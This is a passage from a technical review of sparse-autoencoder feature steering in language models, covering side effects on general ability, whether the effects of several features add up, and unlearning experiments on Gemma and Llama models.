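Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, though hallucinating less implies neither shift. Two of the methods used to steer Llama towards better moral judgement also made its answers more biased, when one would expect them to become less so. These comparisons are weaker evidence, because a change could be unavoidable in one model without being unavoidable in general.

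In the preventative steering experiment, refusals changed before most of the change in hallucination, so it is hard to attribute the change in refusals to reduced hallucination. This argument isn't conclusive, because the hallucination scores were close to 100%, and a score that near its maximum may not reflect a real decline.

The objection is more convincing when ordinary prompts cause the same related change as steering, as they did with Claude 3 Sonnet's answers about abortion and immigration. In such cases, any way of changing one opinion may also change the other.

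Even an unavoidable change can matter to users. A model that is more easily distracted by irrelevant text gives more wrong answers, whether or not a better vector could have prevented this. Researchers can address this objection by stating before the experiment which related changes the target effect implies. They can then report those changes separately and count all others as side effects, including apparent improvements.

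## What happens to general ability when several features are changed at once?

Changing several features at once can severely damage a model's general ability, and it has often done more damage than changing one of them at the same strength. It is much less clear whether the combined loss is larger than the sum of the losses from changing each feature alone. Few experiments test the features both individually and together, and those that come close don't measure abilities unrelated to the features being changed.

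### The additive prediction

Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of unrelated questions correctly, 67% after a change to feature A and 66% after a change to feature B. The additive prediction is the score it would have after both changes if the two losses simply added up, which is 63% here:

additive prediction = score with A + score with B − score with neither

interaction = score with both − additive prediction

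Suppose a model scores 70% with no changes and would score 63% if the losses from two separate feature changes simply added up. If it scores 60% with both changes, the interaction is −3 points, so the combined loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses. If it scores 65%, the interaction is +2 points, so the damage partly cancels, but the model has still lost 5 points.

The calculation only works if A and B are each changed at the same strength in the joint run as in the single runs. It extends to larger groups: for ten features, comparing the total loss with the sum of the individual losses takes 12 runs on the same questions, one with no change, one for each feature alone, and one with all ten changed.

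### Biology features in two small models

In 2024, Farrell and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from Google's Gemma models by changing either one feature or many. Their single-feature test used the first-generation Gemma 2B and the feature for evolution and natural selection. One target question asked what it means that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The model stopped answering it correctly when they clamped the feature to around −20, but its accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions, the measure of general ability, had not dropped even at −30.

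That test had only 97 unrelated questions, all of which the model had answered correctly before. Even if it got all 97 right again, the intervention could still make it fail about 3% of such questions. The effect on the targeted questions also varied. When Farrell and colleagues reordered the options of the bat question, the model answered wrongly in 19 of the 24 orders, about as often as it would by guessing. For other features and questions, it answered wrongly in as few as 2 orders or as many as all 24.

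To remove more knowledge, researchers clamped 10, 20 or 50 features together in the newer Gemma 2 2B. Clamping 10 to 20 features removed much of the target knowledge, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU, the fine-tuning method. Clamping 10 features increased loss on web text less than clamping 20 or 50. For a given amount of unlearning, the number of features made no clear difference to how much MMLU accuracy the model lost.

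It's tempting to conclude that one feature is safe and ten are not. But the two tests differed in much more than the number of features:

| | One feature | 10, 20 or 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2B | Gemma 2 2B |
| Layer | 9 | 3 |
| SAE | Trained by the researchers | Published by Google |
| Features active per token | About 20 | About 59 |
| Unrelated MMLU questions | 97 | 300 |

In an appendix, Farrell and colleagues come closer to a proper comparison. For the older model, they also clamped candidate features one at a time, counted how many unrelated MMLU answers each one broke, and discarded those that broke too many. The strictest version kept only features that broke none. If side effects simply added up, clamping all of these features together at the same strength would break no answers either, so any answer that did break would be due to an interaction. However, they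 used the single-feature tests only as a filter and didn't analyse the joint results this way. The filter would also bias the comparison, because some features pass it by luck. The group's true single-feature losses are therefore larger than zero, and damage that only adds up could look like an interaction.

### Does the direction matter?

A conditional clamp detects tokens related to biology and then adds a large vector at those tokens. Perhaps any large vector added there would make the model fail biology questions.

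Farrell and colleagues tested whether it matters which feature directions are changed. Whenever one of the chosen features was active, they clamped a randomly selected feature to a large negative value instead. In Gemma 2 2B, with ten features, this removed much less of the target knowledge and added more loss on web text than clamping the chosen features did, so the chosen directions mattered. In the older Gemma model, random directions removed the knowledge just as well, which suggests that the removal there depended mostly on detecting when to intervene.

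The conflict is unexplained, and the layers, SAEs and methods of choosing features also differed between the two models. The control measured side effects only as loss on web text, so it can't show whether the broken MMLU answers came from the particular biology directions or from the size of the disturbance.

Later experiments suggest that clamping 10 or 20 features needn't reduce general ability so much. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, accuracy on a set of MMLU questions stayed above 99% with 10 to 20 features at every clamp strength tested, while target knowledge fell sharply at a strength of 25. With 30 features, performance on unrelated material began to fall at the higher strengths. Khoriaty and colleagues also report that their modified clamp preserves more harmless knowledge than Farrell's did. The losses in the 2024 experiment were therefore partly due to the version of the method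 it used.

The result with 30 features doesn't show that the damage compounds either. The extra ten features may each be more harmful on their own, since they come from further down the ranking. Karvonen and colleagues also vary the number of features in SAEBench, but their final score comes from the single best setting, so it doesn't show how damage grows as more features are changed.

### Auto Steer on two Llama models

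In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues measured the side effects of Auto Steer, a commercial tool from Goodfire that changes several features at once. Given a plain-language request such as "be funny", the tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and optimises a value for each feature. It outputs a short list of features and values to apply together.

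The researchers tested 14 requests, ranging from a concise or professional style to an emotional or misleading one. For each request, they gave Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B the same 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and had the models reason before answering. They compared Auto Steer with an unsteered control, with a prompt asking for the behaviour, and with the prompt and Auto Steer together. GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

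| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Control | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | Control | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

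Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 18 points in the 8B model and 12 points in the 70B model. Prompting didn't lower accuracy, but it also produced less of the requested behaviour. In the 70B model it raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, so the stable accuracy there is weak evidence that the behaviour itself does no harm. The 8B model provides better evidence, because adding the prompt to Auto Steer produced both more of the requested behaviour and higher accuracy than Auto Steer alone.

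The design allows an interaction to be calculated, though it is between a prompt and a set of features. In the 8B model, the additive prediction for accuracy is 66.2 + 46.3 − 64.1 = 48.4%. The measured score was 52.9%, so the interaction is +4.5 points. In the 70B model, it is +4.2 points. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt seems to have offset some of the damage from steering, although Sprejer and colleagues didn't test this interaction for statistical significance.

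Accuracy varied widely across behaviours, which the averages don't show. In the 8B model, Auto Steer left accuracy at about 61% for concise, diplomatic and persuasive styles. With 171 questions, each of these scores has a standard error of almost 4 points, so any difference from the control may be due to chance. Accuracy fell to 33% for an emotional style and 32% for humour, and an educational style reduced it to 25%, the score expected from guessing. In the 70B model, a motivational style cut accuracy to 36%.

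The largest losses mostly occurred with behaviours that exam answers don't normally show. Without steering, responses scored about 1 out of 5 for humour or emotion but 4.9 for professionalism. Auto Steer may have needed larger edits to produce the missing behaviours, but Sprejer and colleagues don't report their sizes.

The experiments used only the tool's default strength. As strength rises, accuracy typically stays level and then falls steeply, so a somewhat weaker setting might have preserved far more accuracy. The default may also be a relatively smaller disturbance in the 70B model, which would explain its smaller loss even if it is no more robust.

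### How closely do coherence and accuracy move together?

Sprejer and colleagues also compared the coherence rating of each response with whether its answer was correct. The correlation was 0.302 in the 8B model and 0.307 in the 70B model. Responses rated near 1 were correct 30–35% of the time, and those rated 5 were correct 70–90%.

A large drop in average coherence probably means that accuracy has fallen too, but the coherence rating is a poor guide to whether a single response is correct. A correlation of 0.3 means that coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variance in correctness, and 10–30% of the most coherent responses were wrong.

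Part of the correlation comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted responses without a valid answer tag as wrong, and those responses were usually incoherent. The correlation also held across all four methods, including the unsteered control, so it isn't specific to damage from steering. Difficult questions, for example, could produce both confused explanations and wrong answers.

### Why these studies don't isolate the interaction

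In their main experiments, neither team tested each chosen feature alone and then all of them together at the same strengths. Suppose steering with all five features on an Auto Steer list lowers the score by 18 points. We can't tell from the joint score whether one feature caused the whole drop, each caused 3.6 points of it, or each is harmless alone and harmful only in the group.

In CorrSteer, changing one feature turned 50 correct MMLU answers wrong, and changing 25 features turned 182 wrong. CorrSteer, too, gives no separate count for each of the 25.

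The edit also gets larger as features are added. If n feature directions are perpendicular and a researcher adds each one at strength c, the combined edit has length c√n. Three features therefore move the activation about 1.7 times as far as one, and ten move it about 3.2 times as far. If scores collapse with three features, they might also have collapsed with a single feature at 1.7 times its original strength. Such damage would count as compounding, since it exceeds the sum of the features' separate effects, but it wouldn't show that those particular features interact. The calculation is less direct for conditional clamps, because different features are active on different tokens. Adding features then increases the number of tokens edited as well as the size of some edits.

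### One feature against three

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* comes closest to separating these explanations. It compares changing three features with changing one at the same strength, and then with changes of about the same total size to single features and along random directions. The features concerned introspection and the way a model talks about itself as an AI. It checks for side effects on three unrelated prompts: a recipe for tomato soup, an explanation of a car engine, and instructions for changing a flat tyre.

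The table shows the share of answers to these prompts that an automatic detector flagged as broken, for instance because the same word occurred six times in a row.

| Condition | Gemma 2 2B, amplified | Llama 3.1 8B, suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0% | 0% |
| Three features, same strength each | 58.3% | 20.8% |
| One feature, total size similar to the three | 38.9% | 12.5% |
| Random direction, total size similar to the three | 1.7% | 0% |

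At the same strength, changing three features did far more damage than changing one. For example, one Gemma recipe began "Simple and Delicious Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup". But a stronger push along one feature also broke many answers. In Llama, the difference in the share of broken answers (20.8% against 12.5%) is well within chance. In Gemma, the single push was slightly larger than the joint one (400 against 345) but broke fewer answers. The size of the push may therefore not fully explain the damage, although with 36 answers per condition the gap could still be chance.

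Changes of the same size in random directions did almost no damage, so size alone can't explain the damage. Changes along directions that the model uses are evidently more harmful than changes along arbitrary ones.

These figures don't give an additive prediction for Gemma or Llama, because the comparison includes only one of the three features alone. One of the other two might cause most of the damage. The detector also has a threshold, so text can be damaged and still score 0%. In Llama, the single feature reduced the variety of words in the answers by 20% without triggering the detector, while the three together reduced it by 70%. If each of the other two also reduced it by 20%, the additive prediction would be 60%, fairly close to the measured loss. The effects of the same experiment can therefore appear to compound strongly when measured by the detector, but look nearly additive when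 measured by word variety.

### Pairs and unrelated groups of features

The experiments on Qwen3-1.7B go further by including single features, pairs and all three together. At a strength of −500, suppressing any one feature left the unrelated answers intact. Suppressing any two broke the explanation of the car engine but left most of the recipes and tyre instructions readable. Suppressing all three broke the answers to every unrelated prompt.

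The researchers suggest that the three features can substitute for each other. When one is missing, the model finds content through the other two, and its answers fail only when all three are gone. If so, testing features one at a time would systematically underestimate the damage from removing them together.

The failure on the engine prompt, though, might simply come from the total size of the change. Suppressing each feature alone at −1,000 also broke the model's explanation. Suppressing two features at −500 produces a combined change with a length of roughly 700 to 790, depending on the angle between them. A single feature suppressed by that amount might also have broken the explanation, but the reported tests compare only −500 and −1,000.

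The kind of damage is stronger evidence for substitution. When all three features were suppressed, 7 of 72 answers were recipes with a normal layout but invented codes in place of ingredients and quantities. This happened in 1 of 90 answers for a single-feature change of about the same total size, and in 6 of 2,400 for changes along random directions. The uncertainty ranges for the single-feature and three-feature results overlap slightly.

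To check whether any three features would do the same, the researchers suppressed five other groups of three, matched for total size. None of the 360 resulting answers contained the invented codes. But the detector flagged between 8% and 54% of the answers as broken, depending on the group, compared with 4% for the original three. Random directions of about this size broke 8.5% of answers. Two of the five groups did about that much damage, and the other three did more. The choice of features therefore affects both how much damage a joint edit does and what kind.

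None of this measures general capability in the usual sense, because the researchers ran no capability benchmarks.

### Combining steering vectors

A related problem in experiments with steering vectors is that combining the vectors can change how strongly each one acts. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested four methods of combining up to four writing-style vectors in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With every method, the requested styles became much weaker as more vectors were added, and avoiding incoherent text required new settings for each combination.

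These results don't isolate the interaction either, because the methods of combining vectors alter the vectors themselves. Two methods average the vectors, so in a group of four each has a quarter of the weight it would have alone. This dilution could weaken the requested styles even if the vectors didn't interfere with each other. A third method moves vectors to different layers, and the fourth makes their directions perpendicular. Subbiah and colleagues measured style and coherence in these tests, not accuracy on unrelated tasks.

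Adding vectors without adjusting them keeps each one at its original strength, but the length of their sum depends on the angle between them. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone. If each vector has length 1, the sum of the concise and expert vectors has length 1.05, and the sum of the casual and empathetic vectors has length 1.71. For perpendicular vectors, it would be 1.41.

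The concise–expert combination should therefore disturb the model hardly more than one vector does. But it pushes only 0.55 units along each of its two directions instead of 1, so the target effects shrink too. When side effects appear to cancel, the interventions may have partly undone each other. To rule this out, a joint test has to measure the target effects as well.

### Combinations scored on a benchmark

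Adding features also has diminishing returns for the target effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* found that steering usually improved quickly with the first few top-ranked features, then levelled off or got worse. Some of the later features may have had little effect or the wrong effect even when used alone. When a feature correlated with correct answers fails to improve them, Cho and colleagues mention interference as a possible cause, but they don't distinguish this from the feature having no causal role.

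*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, October 2026) is the most systematic benchmark test of combinations. It scored 1,024 combinations of 16 CorrSteer features on MMLU-Pro, with each feature at a fixed strength. A sum of single-feature effects left about 64% of the variance between combinations unexplained, which is good evidence that the effects of features on a benchmark don't simply add up. But CorrSteer selects features to raise benchmark scores, so these are interactions between target effects. There doesn't yet seem to be an equivalent test of features chosen for another purpose, such as refusal, and scored on unrelated abilities.

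## Can the joint effect be predicted from the single effects?

The joint effect can sometimes be predicted from the single effects, depending on the intervention. When Ma and colleagues removed random subsets of the features a model was already using, a sum of single effects explained roughly 92–98% of the variation between subsets. In their MMLU-Pro steering experiment, mentioned above, a sum explained only about 36% of the variation in accuracy. In both cases they fitted the sum to hundreds of combinations. Predictions of what all the features will do together can be much further off when they are based on testing each feature once, alone.

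### Why a linear decoder doesn't make effects add up

Edits at the same layer add up exactly in the activation, but the later layers are nonlinear, so the edits' effects on behaviour may not add up.

A threshold can make the joint effect of two edits larger or smaller than the sum of their single effects. Suppose a later feature's activity equals an internal score when the score is positive, and is zero otherwise. If the score starts at −1 and each edit raises it by 0.6, either edit alone leaves the feature off, so the single effects sum to zero. Together the edits bring the score to 0.2 and switch the feature on. If the score instead starts at 1 and each edit lowers it by 0.6, each edit alone reduces the feature's activity by 0.6, but the two together reduce it by only 1, not 1.2, because activity can't fall below zero.

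If everything after the edit were linear, the joint effect would exactly equal the sum of the single effects. Ma and colleagues used this to check their method. When they replaced the model's output with a linear function of the edited activation, the sum left less than one part in a trillion of the variation unexplained.

### Removing random subsets of features

For each prompt, the researchers took the 16 SAE features that were most active at one layer and one token. To test a subset S, they subtracted the contributions (activation times decoder direction, zᵢdᵢ) of the selected features outside S:

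h(S) = h − Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the selected features that are not in S

The researchers left everything else unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error, so keeping all 16 features reproduced the original activation. They then ran the remaining layers as usual and recorded one number, g(S). For a prompt that stops just before a verb, for example, g(S) is the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms.

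Sixteen features have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 subsets, too many to test for every prompt. The researchers sampled 384 subsets, including each feature independently with probability 1/2. They fitted their predictions on 256 of these subsets and tested them on the other 128.

### The additivity residual

The simplest prediction gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the features in S:

a(S) = c + Σ wᵢ

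The pairwise version also has a weight for every pair of features that S contains:

a(S) = c + Σ wᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ

With 16 features, the single-effects model has 17 coefficients and the pairwise model has 137. The additivity residual is the share of the variance that the best model of the first kind leaves unexplained:

additivity residual = mean of (g(S) − a(S))² / variance of g(S)

A residual of zero means the effects are perfectly additive, and a residual of 0.05 means a sum of single effects explains 95% of the variance.

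The earlier example with two features, where the interaction is −3 points, shows how this works. The scores are in percent.

| Features changed | Measured score | Best-fitting sum | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70.75 | 70 |
| A | 67 | 66.25 | 67 |
| B | 66 | 65.25 | 66 |
| Both | 60 | 60.75 | 63 |

The four scores have a mean of 65.75 and a variance of 13.19. A sum can't represent an interaction, so the best-fitting sum misses every score by a quarter of the interaction, or 0.75 points. The mean squared error is therefore 0.75² = 0.56, and the residual is 0.56/13.19, or 4.3% of the variance.

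This is where the general formula for pairs comes from. When each feature has an even chance of being included, pairs account for this much of the variance:

pairwise part = (1/16) · Σ (average interaction of features i and j)²

The average is over all combinations of other features that might be present. With only two features there are no others, and the formula again gives 9/16 = 0.56. With more than two, interactions among three or more features can add to the residual.

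### What a small residual can hide

The additive prediction for the full combination is off by 3 points, which is 30% of the actual loss, even though the best-fitting sum leaves only 4.3% of the variance unexplained. The best-fitting sum does better because its weights are fitted to the joint score, whereas the additive prediction uses only the single runs. By the same measure, the additive prediction would leave 17% of the variance unexplained.

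The gap can be far wider with 16 features. Suppose that changing each feature alone causes a loss of 1 point, and that each pair changed together adds 0.1 points. There are 120 pairs, so changing all 16 features causes a loss of 16 + 12 = 28 points, while the single-feature losses add up to only 16. The additivity residual is still only 0.6%, because the fitted weight for each feature includes its interactions with the others in the subset. A random subset contains about eight features, so each feature usually appears with seven or eight others, and its fitted weight is 1.75 points instead of 1.

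The removal experiments have this limitation too. Only 16 of the 65,536 subsets remove exactly one feature, so a sample of 384 usually contains none of them. The residual therefore measures how well a sum of per-feature terms fits typical subsets, which remove about half the features, rather than how well one-at-a-time tests predict the effect of the whole group.

One reported measure does compare combinations with the unedited model. Ma and colleagues counted how often the fitted sum got the direction of the change wrong, for example by predicting a wider gap between the right and wrong answers when the gap narrowed. This happened in 5–13% of held-out combinations, depending on the model and the behaviour. The pairwise model reduced the rate in every setting, to 2–11%.

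### Results for removed features

The main removal experiments covered six behaviours in the models Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the median additivity residual (in percent) over 1,000 prompts at one layer of each model.

| Behaviour | Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Mistral 7B, layer 24 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a name | 3.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
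| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Naming the recipient in a sentence | 4.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Judging which number is greater | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

The effects on recalling facts were less additive than those on repeating names or matching verbs in all three models. The ranking of the other behaviours by additivity was different in each model.

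These low values depend on the layer. In Mistral, the residual for repeating a name was 18% at layer 8 and 2% at layer 24. The residual was lower at the later layer in eight of nine comparisons between an early and a late layer. An early edit passes through more nonlinear layers, so its effects have more chances to interact. This matters for the steering experiments described earlier because several of them edited early layers. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, amplified refusal features at layer 6.

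Later layers don't always give a smaller residual, though. In Llama, the residual rose between layers 21 and 27, from 4.5% to 26% for repeating a name and from 6% to 21% for comparing numbers. The 2–8% range in the table therefore depends partly on which layers the researchers measured.

The size of the edit also matters. Subtracting only half of each contribution reduced the residual in eight of the nine settings where this was tried. Amplification often moves activations much further than removal does, so its effects may well be less additive than these figures suggest, though the experiments didn't test this directly.

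### Are SAE features more additive than other directions?

SAE features interact less than arbitrary mixtures of the same features. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that span the same space and have the same total, then kept and removed mixtures in the same way. The SAE features had the lower median residual in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The difference ranged from 2% with the features versus 12% with the mixtures, for verb agreement in Mistral, to 6.5% versus 6.6%, for number comparison in the same model.

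The gap may arise because SAE features correspond to separate parts of the model's computation, but some of it may come from differences in the size of the features' contributions. Suppose one feature's contribution is much larger than the others and the later layers respond to it nonlinearly. Since the feature is either fully present or fully absent, its single effect includes that nonlinearity. Random mixing divides the large contribution among several mixtures, and the same nonlinearity then appears as interactions between them. The mixtures preserve the total contribution but not the individual sizes, so the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

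An SAE that reconstructs activations more accurately isn't necessarily more additive. In a comparison of six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma 3 1B, reconstruction error had almost no correlation (−0.11 to −0.01) with how often the fitted sum predicted the wrong direction of change. The additivity residual had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with the frequency of these wrong predictions.

### How much do pairs help, and how much data do they need?

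For removals, the fitted sum already ranked held-out combinations almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding pairs raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 settings. Extra coefficients alone don't explain the improvement, because replacing the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen groups of three made the predictions worse in every setting.

The improvement depends on having enough data. With fewer fitting combinations, the pairwise model did not reliably beat the simple sum:

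| Combinations used for fitting | Settings where pairs improved the ranking | Variance left unexplained with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 9 of 18 | 3.1% |
| 192 | 17 of 18 | 1.5% |
| 224 | 18 of 18 | 1.1% |
| 256 | 18 of 18 | 0.9% |

With 160 measurements and 137 coefficients, the model has barely more data than unknowns, so it fits accidents of the sample and carries them over to new combinations. The measured residual therefore has two parts:

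measured residual = variation that no model of this kind can explain + error in estimating the coefficients

The table allows a rough estimate of the size of the second part. By a standard approximation for least squares, fitting P coefficients to M measurements multiplies the unexplained variance by about M/(M − P). For 137 coefficients, that factor is 7.0 with 160 measurements and 2.2 with 256, so the residual should fall by a factor of 3.2 as the data grow. It fell by a factor of 3.4, close to the approximation, which also implies that even with 256 combinations, more than half of the pairwise residual is estimation error. Ma and colleagues warn against treating the residual as a precise value, though they consider it a stable finding that pairs improve the ranking.

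The simple sum has only 17 coefficients, so with 256 measurements its residual is inflated by 7%. The 2–8% figures for removals therefore mostly reflect real interaction.

### Results for added features

The steering experiment adds feature directions instead of removing existing contributions, and it measures the model's score on a benchmark. The researchers used 16 of the MMLU-Pro features that Cho and colleagues had selected in Llama 3.1 8B. Each feature comes from a different layer between 12 and 30 and is added at a fixed strength. The features' labels have little obvious connection with exams. One is for the names of authors and their affiliations, another for criminal activity and its legal consequences, and a third for expressions of passion and enthusiasm.

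The researchers sampled 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations and ran each on the same 1,400 questions, 100 from each of 14 subjects. The language model had to answer without reasoning first, and they took the option letter with the highest logit as its answer. They fitted both predictive models on half the combinations and tested them on the other half.

| Model | Variance left unexplained | Rank correlation |
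|---|---|---|
| Sum of single effects | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Sum with pairs | 0.39 | 0.78 |

The joint effect is far from additive. The sum of the single effects leaves most of the variation unexplained and is mediocre at ranking combinations. Including pairwise effects improves the prediction a lot. The approximation above suggests that they would help even more with unlimited data, because estimation error inflates the residual by about 37% with pairwise effects and by only 3% without them. Correcting for this error gives residuals of roughly 0.29 with pairwise effects and 0.62 without.

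Even the residual for the simple sum is uncertain. In a separate experiment with 16 features, Ma and colleagues fitted on 256 combinations and tested on 128, and the residual was 0.78 instead of 0.64. Estimation error explains only a small part of the difference. The rest presumably depends on which combinations they happened to draw.

In the same test, the residual was 0.26 with 6 features, 0.66 with 10, 0.58 with 14 and 0.79 with 20, so the larger groups were clearly less additive than the smallest one. Residuals for removed features also grew with group size, but much less. For number comparison in Gemma 3 1B, the residual rose from 5% with 6 features to 9% with 20.

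Steering was much less additive than removal, but the reason is unclear because the experiments differed in several ways and none varied these factors separately. The removals were all at the same layer, whereas a steering edit at layer 12 changes the activations to which the edits at layers 14, 15 and so on are added. The removal experiments also measured a continuous quantity, whereas the steering experiments measured accuracy, which changes only when one option overtakes another. Two steering edits that are each too weak to change an answer may therefore change it together.

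### A large share of a small effect

The residual of 0.64 is a share of the variance, which may be small, so the predictions weren't necessarily wrong by many points. When Cho and colleagues steered the same model with one feature in each of 31 layers, its MMLU-Pro score rose only from 32.1% to 34.7%. The scores for combinations of 16 of those features probably differ from each other by even less.

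Suppose the scores of the combinations have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. With a residual of 0.64, the typical error of the fitted sum is √0.64 × 0.5 = 0.4 points, or about six questions out of 1,400. Including pairs in the fit would reduce it to 0.3 points. Differences that small matter when searching for the best combination, but not much when ruling out a loss of 10 points. By contrast, in the example with 16 features that each lower the score by 1 point, the residual is only 0.6%, but the additive prediction is wrong by 12 points.

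Choosing features by their single effects can also work despite interactions. Cho and colleagues selected features this way in their pruned variant, which kept 5 of the 31 on MMLU-Pro. Those 5 together gave a score of 35.1%, slightly above the 34.7% from all 31. The difference is too small to show that pruning helped, but discarding the other 26 features evidently did little harm.

### Differences between subjects

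The overall result hides large differences between subjects. These are five of the 14:

| Subject | Unexplained, single effects | Unexplained, with pairs | Rank correlation, single effects | Rank correlation, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| History | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Chemistry | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Physics | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
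| Law | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

A sum of single effects predicted the scores fairly well in engineering but was almost useless in chemistry and physics. Including pairs helped in chemistry but barely in physics. Of the 14 subjects, including pairs improved the ranking in ten and made it worse in four.

When adding pairwise terms makes predictions worse, the cause must be estimation error, because the pairwise model can set its extra weights to zero and match the simple sum. With unlimited data, it could never do worse. For law, the same correction as before reverses the order of the two residuals, giving about 0.74 for single effects and 0.68 with pairs.

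Each subject has only 100 questions, so one question is worth one percentage point of accuracy, and a handful of questions with nearly tied options can produce much of the variation. Whether the model's answers to those questions change may depend on many features at once. The high residual for physics could mean either that the features interact strongly there, or that they hardly affect physics and the remaining variation is close to arbitrary.

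### Does the damage compound or cancel?

The residual can't show this because it squares the interactions, and it can even be misleading. Suppose that the model in the two-feature example scores 66% with both features changed, instead of 60%. The interaction is now +3 points, so the damage partly cancels. The pairwise part is still 0.56, but the variance is only 2.69. The residual therefore rises from 4.3% to 21%, which makes the less harmful combination look about five times less additive.

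Studies that report the sign have found both kinds of interaction. Most of them removed whole parts of a model instead of SAE features. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested GPT-2 small on sentences where it has to name the right person. Some attention heads normally supply the name, and backup heads take over if those are missing. The study removed eleven main and backup heads together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) removed two early MLPs (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) from GPT-2 small on a task that involves comparing years. *Accordion* (2026) used a model that runs some of its layers twice and removed the contributions of three second runs. The table compares the joint losses with the sums of the single losses, in each study's own units.

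| Parts removed | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Main and backup attention heads | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Two early MLPs | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| Repeats of three adjacent layers | 24.65 | 8.07 |
| Repeats of three spaced layers | 16.32 | 16.49 |

The effects of the attention heads and the two MLPs compound, those of the adjacent layers cancel, and those of the spaced layers are almost exactly additive. The effects of an equally large random set of attention heads are also roughly additive.

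*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* offers an explanation for the sign. If one part works on the output of another, removing the earlier part already takes away some of what the later part would have contributed, so the joint loss is smaller than the sum. If two parts can perform the same function, removing only one has little effect because the other still performs it, so the joint loss is larger than the sum. The study found both patterns among the same four MLPs. The second pattern fits the earlier suggestion that three features in Qwen3-1.7B can substitute for each other, although nobody has shown that SAE features in general follow the same rule.

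If it holds for features, testing them one at a time is least reliable for groups of features that do similar jobs. These groups are common because researchers often pick several features for the same concept.

### Predicting effects on unrelated abilities

The steering experiment measured a target effect, not a side effect. The removal experiments have a similar limitation, because Ma and colleagues removed the features most active on the prompt being tested. Neither shows whether, for example, the damage to arithmetic from intervening on several refusal features equals the sum of the damage from intervening on each one.

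*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a small experiment that used directional ablation to remove the two strongest French features at each layer, separately and together, and measured the loss on French, Spanish and Japanese text. In some layers, removing both features raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the separate increases. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint increase was about equal to the sum in every layer.

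The target effect compounded, while the side effects were roughly additive. The Japanese result is weak evidence for additivity because the increases in loss were too close to zero to test it well. The Spanish result is more informative because the loss rose substantially in some layers and the effects were still roughly additive. The rise was partly because the second French feature was also one of the two strongest Spanish features in six of those layers.

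The study concludes that the features of any language reinforce each other in this way, but that claim is broader than its result for French, which held only in some layers. The study tested only two features at a time and measured only the loss on text, not accuracy on any task.

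## Which ways of intervening do less damage, alone and in combination?

The best-supported way to limit damage is to intervene only when the text concerns the target. Choosing better directions and varying the strength from token to token also improve the balance between steering and fluency, but there is little evidence on how they affect unrelated abilities. Three studies from 2026 disagree about whether adding vectors together is good enough for steering several traits at once, and only one of them measured general capability.

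A weaker intervention usually does less damage, so one method is gentler than another only if it does less damage for the same target effect or produces a larger target effect for the same damage.

### Prompting as the baseline

The simplest alternative to steering is to prompt the model for the behaviour. A prompt is real text, so it can't push activations outside the range that text produces. In the Auto Steer experiments, prompting left MMLU accuracy intact while steering lowered it by 12 to 18 points, but prompting changed behaviour less. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) acknowledge in *Steer Like the LLM* that it is still hard to outperform prompting with steering.

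Prompting has weaknesses too. Text in the user's input can override an instruction, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests may still refuse when instructed to comply. Prompts can also have side effects, as they did with Claude 3 Sonnet's political answers.

### Acting only on relevant inputs

Farrell's conditional clamp decides token by token, so a history question about the plague can trigger it on a word or two. The dynamic guardrails in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* first decide whether the whole input concerns the target:

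1. Score each SAE feature by its average squared activation on hazardous text and on ordinary text. Keep the features with the highest ratios between the two, and from those select the 10 or 20 that score highest on hazardous text.
2. For each ordinary passage, calculate the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active. Set the threshold so that 95% of the passages fall below it.
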